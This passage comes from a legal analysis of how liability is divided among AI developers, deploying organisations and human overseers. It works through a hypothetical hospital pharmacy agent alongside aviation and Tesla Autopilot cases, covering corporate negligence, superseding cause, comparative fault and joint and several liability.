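The clause may also fail to reach the people who need it, because the hospital's lawyers may be the only ones who read the contract. The hospital's managers set the pace, so they need to know how many errors pharmacists miss at different speeds. The pharmacist needs to know what the errors look like.

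A bill in the US Congress would give some protection to developers whose tools professionals use, and the developer could also argue that the pharmacist is a learned intermediary. But the learned intermediary doctrine assumes the professional will exercise independent judgment, combining knowledge of the product with knowledge of the patient, and a pharmacist with one minute per order has little chance to do so. The doctrine also developed to decide who should warn the patient, while the patient's complaint here is that nobody caught a wrong dose.

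The developer's knowledge also weakens its attempt to put all the blame on the hospital or the pharmacist. In *Taylor*, the Washington court allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves the maker of liability. The court explained that a maker can use this defence when it gave a warning and did not foresee that the user would ignore it. Intuitive could plausibly argue that it did not expect a surgeon to disregard three specific pieces of advice in one operation. A developer whose records show a customer approving an order every minute would find it much harder to argue that it did not expect its warning to be ignored.

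The hospital would still deserve much of the blame, because it could have hired more pharmacists or used the agent for fewer orders. The clause would protect the developer better if it sold access to thousands of customers and had no idea how any of them staffed their reviews. A hospital can know how fast its pharmacists review orders without knowing how many wrong doses they miss at that pace. If the developer had also told the hospital that number, most of the responsibility would move to the hospital.

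Under the Minnesota ruling, the developer would have no duty to train the pharmacists. If it sold the hospital a course that was meant to include practice on planted errors but left that practice out, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, but the injured patient might have no claim over the missing training. In a state that follows the dissent, the patient might have a claim. Training would not make an impossible pace safe, though. In the Pakistani trial, even trained doctors did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors.

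### Why a warning does not usually excuse a worse design

A developer that gives an excellent warning about a danger may still be at fault for not removing it. Washington's statute treats unsafe design and inadequate warnings as separate failures. The rabies vaccine qualified for the exception for unavoidably unsafe products because, at the time, nobody knew how to make it safe. A danger that the maker could remove at reasonable cost is avoidable, even if the warning describes it accurately.

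One reason for this rule is that people forget information, which is also why it ranks last among the controls for medical devices. Another is that if a warning were always enough, makers could replace expensive engineering with a paragraph of text and leave users and victims to bear the losses from every lapse.

*Taylor* did not test this point, because the trial judge had dismissed the claim that the robot itself was defective. In the pharmacy, the hospital built the agent and could have added a hard limit on doses, so this argument may count against the hospital more than the developer. The developer has a stronger defence against the claim that its model should never propose a wrong dose, since no known design achieves that. It might even argue that the model is unavoidably unsafe. But a court might refuse to extend that exception to software, and the Washington court has already said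 that it must apply the exception sparingly. Even if the exception applied, the developer would first have to show that its warnings were adequate, and a bare instruction to review all outputs would probably not be enough.

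## The duties of the operating organisation and of the person at the controls

The deployer has duties of its own, however good the developer's design and warnings are. An airline or hospital chooses which system to buy and what to use it for. It hires and trains the people who supervise the system, sets their workload and checks how well they do it. It is also usually the first to hear about near misses. A deployer that neglects these tasks can be liable even if the product has no defect.

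*Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) describes how German law applies this idea to companies that combine people with AI. A company must carefully select, instruct and supervise its staff and, in principle, its AI systems. It must also coordinate how they work together, which in the pharmacy includes leaving enough time for checks. The company only has to do what is "possible" and "reasonable", so it doesn't have to prevent every accident.

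### Training, staffing and workload as legal duties

US airline rules set out many of these duties in detail. An airline must run an approved training programme, test its pilots regularly and operate a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and dealing with hazards in its operations. The rules also limit a crew of two to eight or nine hours of flying in one duty period, depending on when they start. If a pilot reports being too tired to fly safely, the airline may not assign the flight and the pilot may not accept it.

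Hospitals have fewer numerical limits, so courts have defined more of their duties, through a doctrine called corporate negligence. An early case was *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A college football player broke his leg, a tight cast cut off the circulation, and surgeons eventually amputated below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. One sufficient ground was that the hospital had too few trained nurses able to recognise and report the gangrene.

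In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients. The hospital must maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, select competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. The patient has to show that the hospital knew or should have known about the failing. Fred Taylor's hospital let his surgeon use the da Vinci robot alone after two supervised operations, which left it open to this kind of claim.

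### Four minutes over the Atlantic

A crash in 2009 led French courts to consider how far an airline and an aircraft maker are responsible when pilots mishandle an emergency. On 1 June, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit of the Airbus A330. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

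The pilots needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust until the speed readings returned. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet. All the speed displays were working again after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

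French accident investigators concluded that the pilots had made inappropriate control inputs and never understood that they were stalling. But they also found reasons why other crews might have done the same. Both co-pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the months before the crash, but never at high altitude. Their training met the regulations, even though it had not covered flying by hand or recovering from a stall at high altitude.

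The cockpit displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message made this clear to the pilots, who instead saw a rapid series of messages about other effects of the failure. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and reappeared, and may have suggested that raising the nose was correct.

The stall warning could also mislead them. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the warning, so the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the right response, could therefore restart the warning. The co-pilot seems to have reacted at least twice by pulling the nose back up.

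Crews on earlier flights had met the same icing problem and repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for it, and some had dismissed stall warnings as false. Because those aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, Air France, Airbus and the regulators believed the procedure kept the risk under control. They concentrated on the probes, and nobody acted on the evidence in the incident reports about how pilots actually behaved. Air France fitted the first of its aircraft with a new model of probe only two days before the crash.

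### The acquittal and the conviction

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but an appeal court revived it in 2021. Airbus and Air France went on trial for involuntary manslaughter in 2022, and even the prosecutors argued against a conviction. The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023, although it found that both had been negligent. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, while the newspaper Daily Sabah reports two by the airline. Airbus, for example, had not combined different airlines' reports to see the wider pattern, and Air France had not reminded its pilots of earlier incidents.

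The court acquitted both companies because it found "no certain causal link" between these errors and the crash, according to DW's *France* (2023). A probable link was not enough for a criminal conviction, though the judge said both companies remained responsible for the damage under civil law.

The prosecution appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. Each must pay €225,000, the maximum fine, plus the costs of the proceedings, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The court's summary of its findings, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), attributes four faults to Airbus:

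- It did not add a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure, which could have appeared within seconds and helped the crew react correctly.
- It did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts had told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- It kept the failure in the "major" category when it should have been "hazardous". The court held that this stood in the way of a regulatory order on procedures and training, and of grounding the aircraft.
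- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about the danger, which delayed their decisions on training.

Air France was at fault for training that did not prepare pilots for this situation and for making too little use of what its own crews had reported about probe icing in 2008 and 2009. The airline's representative had told the court that it could have trained pilots at high altitude, but "we did not do so because we sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). That belief is a weak defence, however sincere, because the airline's own crews had repeatedly reported the problem.

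The handling of incident reports is the clearest example of a duty that the operator has independently of the manufacturer. Airbus should have told Air France more, but Air France did not need Airbus to tell it what its own pilots had experienced. Both companies could therefore be fully at fault for the same gap in the pilots' preparation.

The conviction is not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and stressed that the ruling contradicted earlier decisions in the company's favour. Air France said it would appeal too. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the Court of Cassation reviews only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, not the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. The appeals appear to be still pending as of early December 2026.

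### What remains of the pilot-error argument

Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash, breaking the causal chain back to the company. The appeal court rejected this. Its presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). If a company had a duty to prepare pilots for an emergency and failed to do so, it cannot easily escape blame by pointing to their mistakes, because the preparation was meant to prevent those mistakes.

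The two courts also seem to have asked different questions about causation. The trial court was not certain that better information would have saved the flight. The appeal court held that each fault contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the situation in which 228 people died. That is easier to prove, because it does not strictly require certainty that a better-prepared crew would have recovered. An American patient suing for damages would not need certainty on either question. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", so the "probable" link that was too weak for a conviction in 2023 might well be enough.

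The ruling does not show that the pilots flew well. The national pilots' union, a civil party to the case, welcomed it in SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as confirmation that an isolated human error could not explain the crash. That is a fair reading, though the union has an obvious interest in it. The phrase "solely and entirely" goes further, and it is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings if it means that the pilots' actions did not contribute to the crash. It makes more sense as a statement about who was legally to blame. Each company received the maximum fine, so the equal fines do not mean that the court split responsibility in half.

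French judges soon applied similar reasoning to another airline. In July 2014 an MD-83 that the Spanish company Swiftair was flying for Air Algérie crashed in Mali, killing all 116 people on board. The aircraft had stalled in icing conditions with an anti-icing system switched off. On 28 September 2026 a Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the same maximum fine. The court found that negligence in training the crew had "certainly" contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026) reports that the captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check and that the crew had missed refresher flights required after a period of inactivity.

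Swiftair said it had followed the safety regulations, and a Spanish court had earlier dismissed the case against it. The airline had ten days to appeal against the French conviction. That conviction rests on the operator's own failings, without any finding against the aircraft's maker, so an airline can be guilty of failing to prepare its pilots whether or not the manufacturer also did something wrong.

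### The moral crumple zone

The French courts were judging companies after the pilots had died. When the person at the controls survives, that person is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though that human had only limited control over what happened. Flight 447 was one of Elish's examples, because early public accounts focused on the pilots' incompetence and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their task.

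This idea applies only when the person's control is limited. Someone who could easily have prevented an accident and chose not to is at fault. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a difficult test because the safety driver had considerable control and could brake or steer at any time. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, or at least reduce the impact.

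But the NTSB also found serious failings at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of drivers, and its failure to guard against their complacency, among the contributing causes.

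Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. "Moral crumple zone" therefore fits the criminal outcome better than the driver's conduct. The driver deserved some blame for watching a show, but Uber had removed a colleague who might have noticed, and it had neglected the recordings that could have revealed the habit. A fair allocation would have held both responsible, though Uber did settle with Herzberg's family.

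French criminal law makes the opposite outcome, in which a company is convicted but its managers are not, more likely. A company that contributes indirectly to a death can be guilty through ordinary negligence, while an individual in the same position must have committed a more serious fault. This partly explains how a court could convict two companies but no managers. According to Airways, some of the Brazilian families were disappointed that no executives had faced charges.

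### Whether personal duty keeps people attentive

Reducing the overseer's responsibility weakens their incentive to check carefully. A pharmacist who faced no consequences for approving an overdose would have one less reason to look closely at the next order. Licensing boards and disciplinary rules exist partly to maintain that incentive.

Some experimental evidence supports this argument. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were held accountable for other aspects of the task. But in an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally responsible were more likely to double-check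 the automation.

What the employer rewards therefore matters, as does whether it holds people responsible. If a hospital judges its pharmacists by how many orders they clear in an hour, they face daily pressure to hurry even though they could be disciplined for missing an overdose. Personal responsibility works best for things the overseer controls, such as whether to look at the screen, ask for help or report that the workload is unsafe.

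### When the employer pays

An injured patient in the United States rarely has to rely on the overseer's own money for compensation, because the employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence even if it trained and supervised that person well. Mayrhofer points out that French law is also strict on employers, but that under German tort law an employer is liable only if it was itself at fault. German courts presume that fault, so the employer must prove that it took proper care.

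Employers have to pay partly because they profit from the work and can change how people do it. Mayrhofer adds that a victim can usually identify the company more easily than the individual, and that the company usually has more money. The rule also limits the moral crumple zone in civil cases, but it does less to protect the pharmacist's licence or reputation.

The rule has two gaps that make a hospital's own duties important. It usually covers employees but not independent contractors, so a hospital that hired an outside firm to approve orders remotely might not be liable for that firm's mistakes. It also requires the employee to have been negligent, and a pharmacist who did as well as any peer could at that pace may not have been negligent. The patient would then need to prove that the hospital itself was negligent in setting the pace.

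### One approval a minute

The evidence for that claim would be strong, because the hospital chose the pace and its computer records would show the time of every approval. *Darling* supports treating inadequate staffing as the hospital's own fault, and *Thompson* supports a claim that it failed to adopt safe rules. The hospital could reply that no regulation sets a maximum number of orders, but the appeal court found Air France's training inadequate even though it met the regulations.

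The hospital would also struggle to claim it had no warning. At three wrong orders a shift and one shift a day, the agent proposes about 90 wrong orders in a 30-day month. If the pharmacist catches 60% of them, the records contain 54 rejected orders, and another 36 have gone through. Each rejection is a warning, like the incident reports Air France received from its crews.

The hospital could not work out from rejections alone how many errors it was missing. It could ask a second pharmacist to recheck approved orders, but only about one in 500 would be wrong, so a small sample might contain no errors. It could get an estimate much sooner by planting known errors and counting how many were approved. A hospital that saw dozens of rejections a month and never tried to measure how many errors it missed would have made roughly the mistake that the French court attributed to Air France.

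The pharmacist's share of the blame depends on how they acted during the shift. A pharmacist who approved orders while watching a show would resemble the Uber driver and deserve serious blame, although the hospital would still have to explain why nobody noticed. A pharmacist who checked as carefully as the pace allowed would deserve little blame. One who knew the pace was unsafe and said nothing would fall in between, because professionals are expected to speak up. That silence should count for more if the hospital gave its pharmacists a real way to refuse, as the fatigue rules give pilots. If a pharmacist had complained and managers had changed nothing, the complaint would be some of the best evidence against the hospital.

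## Dividing fault when the human's failure came last

The pharmacist's approval was the last act before the overdose, so the developer can argue that no other act matters. Airbus made a similar argument about the pilots of Flight 447. An American court would first decide whether the last mistake relieves everyone else of liability. If it does not, the jury usually divides the blame by percentage.

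### When a later mistake ends an earlier party's liability

A superseding cause is a later act so independent or unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. An act doesn't qualify just because it came last, since one injury can have several legal causes. A better test is whether the later act was part of the risk that made the earlier conduct dangerous. Suppose a builder leaves a hole in a pavement uncovered and a pedestrian falls in while looking elsewhere. The builder remains liable because inattentive pedestrians are one reason to cover holes. If somebody pushes an enemy into the hole, the builder has a much better defence.

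The 1965 Restatement of Torts adopts this reasoning. If the likelihood of a later act is what made the earlier party negligent, that act does not relieve the earlier party of liability.

An agent that sometimes proposes overdoses is dangerous mainly because a pharmacist may approve one. A careless approval is therefore part of that risk and is unlikely to be a superseding cause. It would be different if the pharmacist recognised the overdose and approved it to harm the patient. The case is harder if the pharmacist lets an unqualified assistant approve orders under the pharmacist's login. That is a serious breach of duty, but a court might still find it foreseeable if one pharmacist could not keep up with the work.

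A mistake that isn't a superseding cause can still reduce what the other parties pay. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame. Victims who were partly at fault usually recover less, as Gary Prokop's family would have after the Cirrus crash. The patient in the hypothetical hospital case did nothing wrong, so the percentages only determine how the responsible parties split the $10 million.

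### The wrong beacon near Cali

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when its pilots lost track of their position. They decided to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their charts identified by the letter R. But in the aircraft's navigation database, R selected a beacon near Bogotá, and pilots had to type Rozo's full name to select it. The crew entered R, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. It hit one, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard.

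Jeppesen Sanderson had supplied the database and Honeywell had made the flight computer. American and its insurers paid victims and families about $300 million, then tried to recover part of it from the two companies. According to Flight International, American accepted that its crew's mistakes were primarily to blame but argued that "a defective database" had contributed. It also accused the companies of knowingly leaving the defect uncorrected for years. They replied that pilots could have called up the right beacon and that the crew was at fault.

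CBS News' *Jury* reports that a federal judge ruled in 1997 that the crew caused the crash and that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. An appeals court rejected that ruling and left the question to a jury. In 2000, after a nine-week trial, jurors found that Jeppesen and Honeywell had produced a defective product. They assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell.

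Those shares of $300 million come to $225 million for American, $51 million for Jeppesen and $24 million for Honeywell. After the verdict, the court still had to hold hearings on how much Jeppesen and Honeywell owed, so the final payments may have been different.

The result fits the test for a superseding cause. A database that selects an unexpected beacon is dangerous because a pilot may enter the code and not notice which beacon was selected. The pilots' failure to notice was therefore part of the risk, even though they had final authority over the aircraft and could have checked where it was going.

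Jeppesen's position also resembles that of an AI developer whose model a hospital builds into its own agent. Jeppesen supplied information for a machine another company made, and its share of the fault was more than twice that company's. However, Jeppesen could have corrected the entry for one beacon, whereas no developer can anticipate and fix every wrong dose its model might propose.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

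*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most relevant recent verdict on over-reliance. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It had limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the speed control by pressing the accelerator and reached 62, while Autopilot continued to steer.

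McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The Tesla ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning about them. McGee later admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road.

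Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla. They relied on four main criticisms:

- Autopilot worked on roads where Tesla's own manual told drivers not to use its steering function. The plaintiffs said that Cadillac's rival system already blocked use outside suitable roads.
- Tesla did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. It monitored them through their hands on the steering wheel, not through a camera.
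- The emergency braking and collision warning did not respond to the parked Tahoe. Tesla had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane.
- Tesla's warnings about Autopilot's limits were inadequate.

Tesla replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this as a reason to end the case before trial. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains that under Florida law, a legal cause need not be the only or main cause. The plaintiffs also had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Federal regulators had found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it without doing enough to keep them attentive.

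The plaintiffs' case was weakest on the but-for test. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for a phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. One expert had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

The theory about inattentive drivers deals with this problem best because Tesla had evidence about McGee himself. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had already had one strikeout on the final drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three forced disengagements. Under that rule, McGee might well have been steering the car himself that night, and a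 driver who knows the car isn't steering has a stronger reason not to reach for a phone. Nobody can prove that he would have left the phone on the floor, but a civil jury only has to decide what was more likely.

The braking theory is weaker. Tesla's expert ran night-time tests on a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, and Tesla argued that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the test cars had their driver-assistance features turned off. Bloom let the jury see the night-time tests but excluded daylight tests the expert had run at 25 miles per hour.

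Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn about distracted driving because everyone knows the danger. Bloom wrote in the order that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was not obvious enough for her to decide the question without the jury. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. This distinction could matter for AI, because a pharmacist can know that checking is part of the job without knowing how often the model is wrong.

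In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $242.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

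Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case appears to still be pending as of early December 2026.

### The arguments in the Tesla appeal

In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), which Bloom rejected, Tesla argues that McGee was driving the car himself because he had his hands on the wheel and had overridden the speed control for at least 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla cites a 1980 decision in which a federal appeals court, applying Florida law, held that an aircraft's design did not cause an accident because the pilot had been careless in the pre-flight check and misused the instruments. It also quotes a Florida ruling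 that a maker isn't liable merely because its product gave somebody "the opportunity to be careless".

That principle is reasonable, since almost any product gives people a chance to be careless. But the plaintiffs went further and claimed that Autopilot made carelessness more likely. They argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that McGee's reliance on Autopilot should excuse Tesla only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". McGee's inattention is hard to describe that way, because Tesla's own system had recorded 23 strikeouts.

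Business groups have supported Tesla in the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected the missing features, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety technology. It also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that pose no danger and be hit from behind. This is a good argument against the braking theory, but it has less force against restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, because a restriction does not create the same risk of false braking.

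Tesla also argues that precedent requires a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for even one of the theories against it, since the verdict did not specify which ones the jury accepted. Insufficient evidence for the braking theory could therefore undo the whole verdict, even if the evidence about McGee's strikeouts was strong enough to support it alone.

The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. Florida permits them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, proved by clear and convincing evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that Tesla followed industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was less at fault than the driver. The group also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on facts the group considers similar.

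Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argue for limiting punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla's preferred constitutional limit, equal to its share of the compensatory damages, would reduce the total to about $85 million. McGee's 67% share of the fault lowers both limits, because they are based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages rather than the full $129 million. Three times the full amount would be $387 million, which is more than the punitive award.

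### Who bears the risk that somebody cannot pay

Once a jury has set each party's percentage of fault, another rule determines how much the victim can collect from each party. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. A party that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. Under several-only liability, each party owes the victim only its own percentage of the loss.

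Florida generally uses several-only liability, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The remaining $86.4 million was McGee's share. If his settlement was smaller than that, the plaintiffs bear the difference.

Joint and several liability and several-only liability lead to the same final division if every wrongdoer can pay, although joint and several liability is more convenient for the victim. If one wrongdoer is insolvent, the others bear that wrongdoer's share under joint and several liability, while the victim bears it under several-only liability.

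Both outcomes can seem unfair. Suppose American had gone bankrupt after the Cali crash, before paying anyone. Under joint and several liability, the victims' families could have collected all $300 million from Honeywell, which was only 8% at fault. Under several-only liability, they would have lost American's $225 million, although they were not at fault. The second outcome is harder to justify, since Honeywell at least contributed to the crash. But a company that risks paying for everyone else's mistakes may charge more or refuse to supply customers with weak finances. Some states compromise by imposing joint liability only on parties whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often 50%.

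### Airlines pay passengers first

Passengers on international flights avoid much of this dispute under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which makes an airline liable if an accident on board kills or injures a passenger. Up to a threshold, currently about $200,000 per passenger, the airline must pay proven losses even if it did nothing wrong, although it can reduce the payment if the passenger was partly to blame. To avoid paying losses above the threshold, it must prove that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

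This puts the burden of proof on the airline, which has the training files, maintenance records and crew reports. It also means that who acted last hardly matters to the passenger, because the airline can't avoid the claim by blaming its own pilots.

The treaty preserves the airline's right to recover money from others, such as the aircraft's maker. The airline and the maker can argue about the database, the cockpit display or the pilots' training after the families have received compensation. The Cali crash happened before the treaty existed, but American also paid the families first and then sought money from its suppliers.

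Passengers and their families can also bring product liability claims against the aircraft's maker, because the treaty governs only claims against airlines. The families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims brought such claims against Boeing, which admitted responsibility. The treaty rules out punitive damages against the airline, so a verdict like the one against Tesla would be possible only against the maker.

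A similar rule for hospitals would let the patient collect the $10 million from the hospital without proving whether the model, the pace or the pharmacist was to blame. The hospital would then have a strong reason to keep good records, because it would need them to recover anything from the developer. No such treaty or general rule exists for medical AI, so an injured patient will usually have to prove fault or a defect.

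### Dividing the pharmacy's $10 million

To compare the rules, suppose a jury puts the hospital's share of fault at 55%, the developer's at 30% and the pharmacist's at 15%. The hospital is liable for its employee's negligence, so it has to pay $5.5 million for its own fault and $1.5 million for the pharmacist's, or $7 million in total. The developer's share is $3 million.

| Situation | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient's unpaid loss |
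|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, under either rule | $7 million | $3 million | None |
| Hospital can pay only $2 million, joint and several | $2 million | $8 million | None |
| Hospital can pay only $2 million, several-only | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Hospital can pay nothing, joint and several | None | $10 million | None |
| Hospital can pay nothing, several-only | None | $3 million | $7 million |

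The table shows the outcome after any claims for contribution and assumes that the pharmacist has no money or insurance. That assumption matters when the hospital is insolvent, because an employer's liability usually adds to the employee's own rather than replacing it, so the patient could still pursue the pharmacist for $1.5 million. If the pharmacist had enough insurance, the patient's unpaid loss in the last row would fall from $7 million to $5.5 million. An uninsured pharmacist who did what the hospital's pace allowed could face financial ruin because the hospital was insolvent.

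In a state with a 50% threshold, the developer would pay only $3 million even if the hospital were insolvent. The developer's lawyers would fight hard to keep its share below 50%, because at 49% it would owe $4.9 million, while at 51% it could owe the full $10 million.

A settlement can also change how much the developer pays. Suppose the hospital settles with the patient for $4 million before trial, and the jury then returns the same percentages. Under several-only liability, the developer still pays $3 million, so the patient receives $7 million in total. Under joint and several liability, some states subtract the hospital's payment from the $10 million, leaving the developer to pay $6 million. In many states, a good-faith settlement also protects the hospital from a contribution claim, so the developer would pay twice its share because the hospital settled for less than its own. Other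 states avoid this by subtracting the hospital's full $7 million share. The developer then pays $3 million, and the patient receives $3 million less than the jury awarded.

A contract between the hospital and the developer can change how they share the loss, for example by capping what the developer must repay. But it normally can't limit what the patient may claim from the developer, because the patient never agreed to it.

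These rules affect how companies behave before anything goes wrong. Under joint and several liability, a developer may have to pay the whole $10 million, so it has a reason to check whether its customers carry enough insurance and staff their reviews properly. It has less reason to care whether a customer can pay if it can never owe more than its own share. This is a practical argument for joint and several liability when a product's safety depends on the customer's staff, although small or financially weak hospitals may then find it harder to get the product.

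### What the percentages leave out

Juries have no formula for converting evidence into percentages. The American Law Institute's later guidance on apportionment lists factors for them to consider but doesn't specify how much weight each should get: the nature of each party's conduct, including how much it knew about the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. On the same evidence, one reasonable jury could put a developer's share at 20% and another at 40%, a difference of $2 million in the pharmacy case.

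Jurors usually do not explain how they divide fault. Tesla's 33% might reflect the lack of restrictions on where Autopilot worked, McGee's strikeouts or the way the company promoted the system. Tesla says that evidence about its handling of the crash data and about Elon Musk's public statements unfairly influenced the jury. If so, part of the 33% may be unrelated to the car's design. Electrek reports, however, that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

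The percentages also depend on who the parties were. McGee owned the car and supervised it himself, so the *Benavides* jury never had to consider a deployer that set his workload. The Cali jury assigned American a single share of 75%, without separating the pilots' mistakes from the airline's training. Neither verdict shows how to divide the remaining 70% between the invented hospital and its pharmacist.

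These cases are too weak a basis for estimating what share of the blame developers usually bear when a human fails to catch an error. The two companies in the Cali case bore 25% between them, and Tesla's share was 33% in a verdict now under appeal. The Cirrus jury put the maker's share at 37.5%, but the courts overturned its verdict. Most such disputes settle without a jury, and the ones that reach trial are not a random sample.

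## What current AI law and contracts ask of developers and deployers

The juries in the Cali and Tesla cases divided the blame under general rules that are older than AI. Legislators have begun to write rules for AI itself, and the European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act sets duties for developers and deployers that apply before anything goes wrong, and its revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation afterwards. The United States has a few state statutes and some early court rulings. Contracts between developers and deployers settle much of what these laws leave open.

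### How the AI Act divides the work of oversight

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows two ways for a system to qualify. It may have a listed use, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or triaging emergency patients. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale, as with many medical devices.

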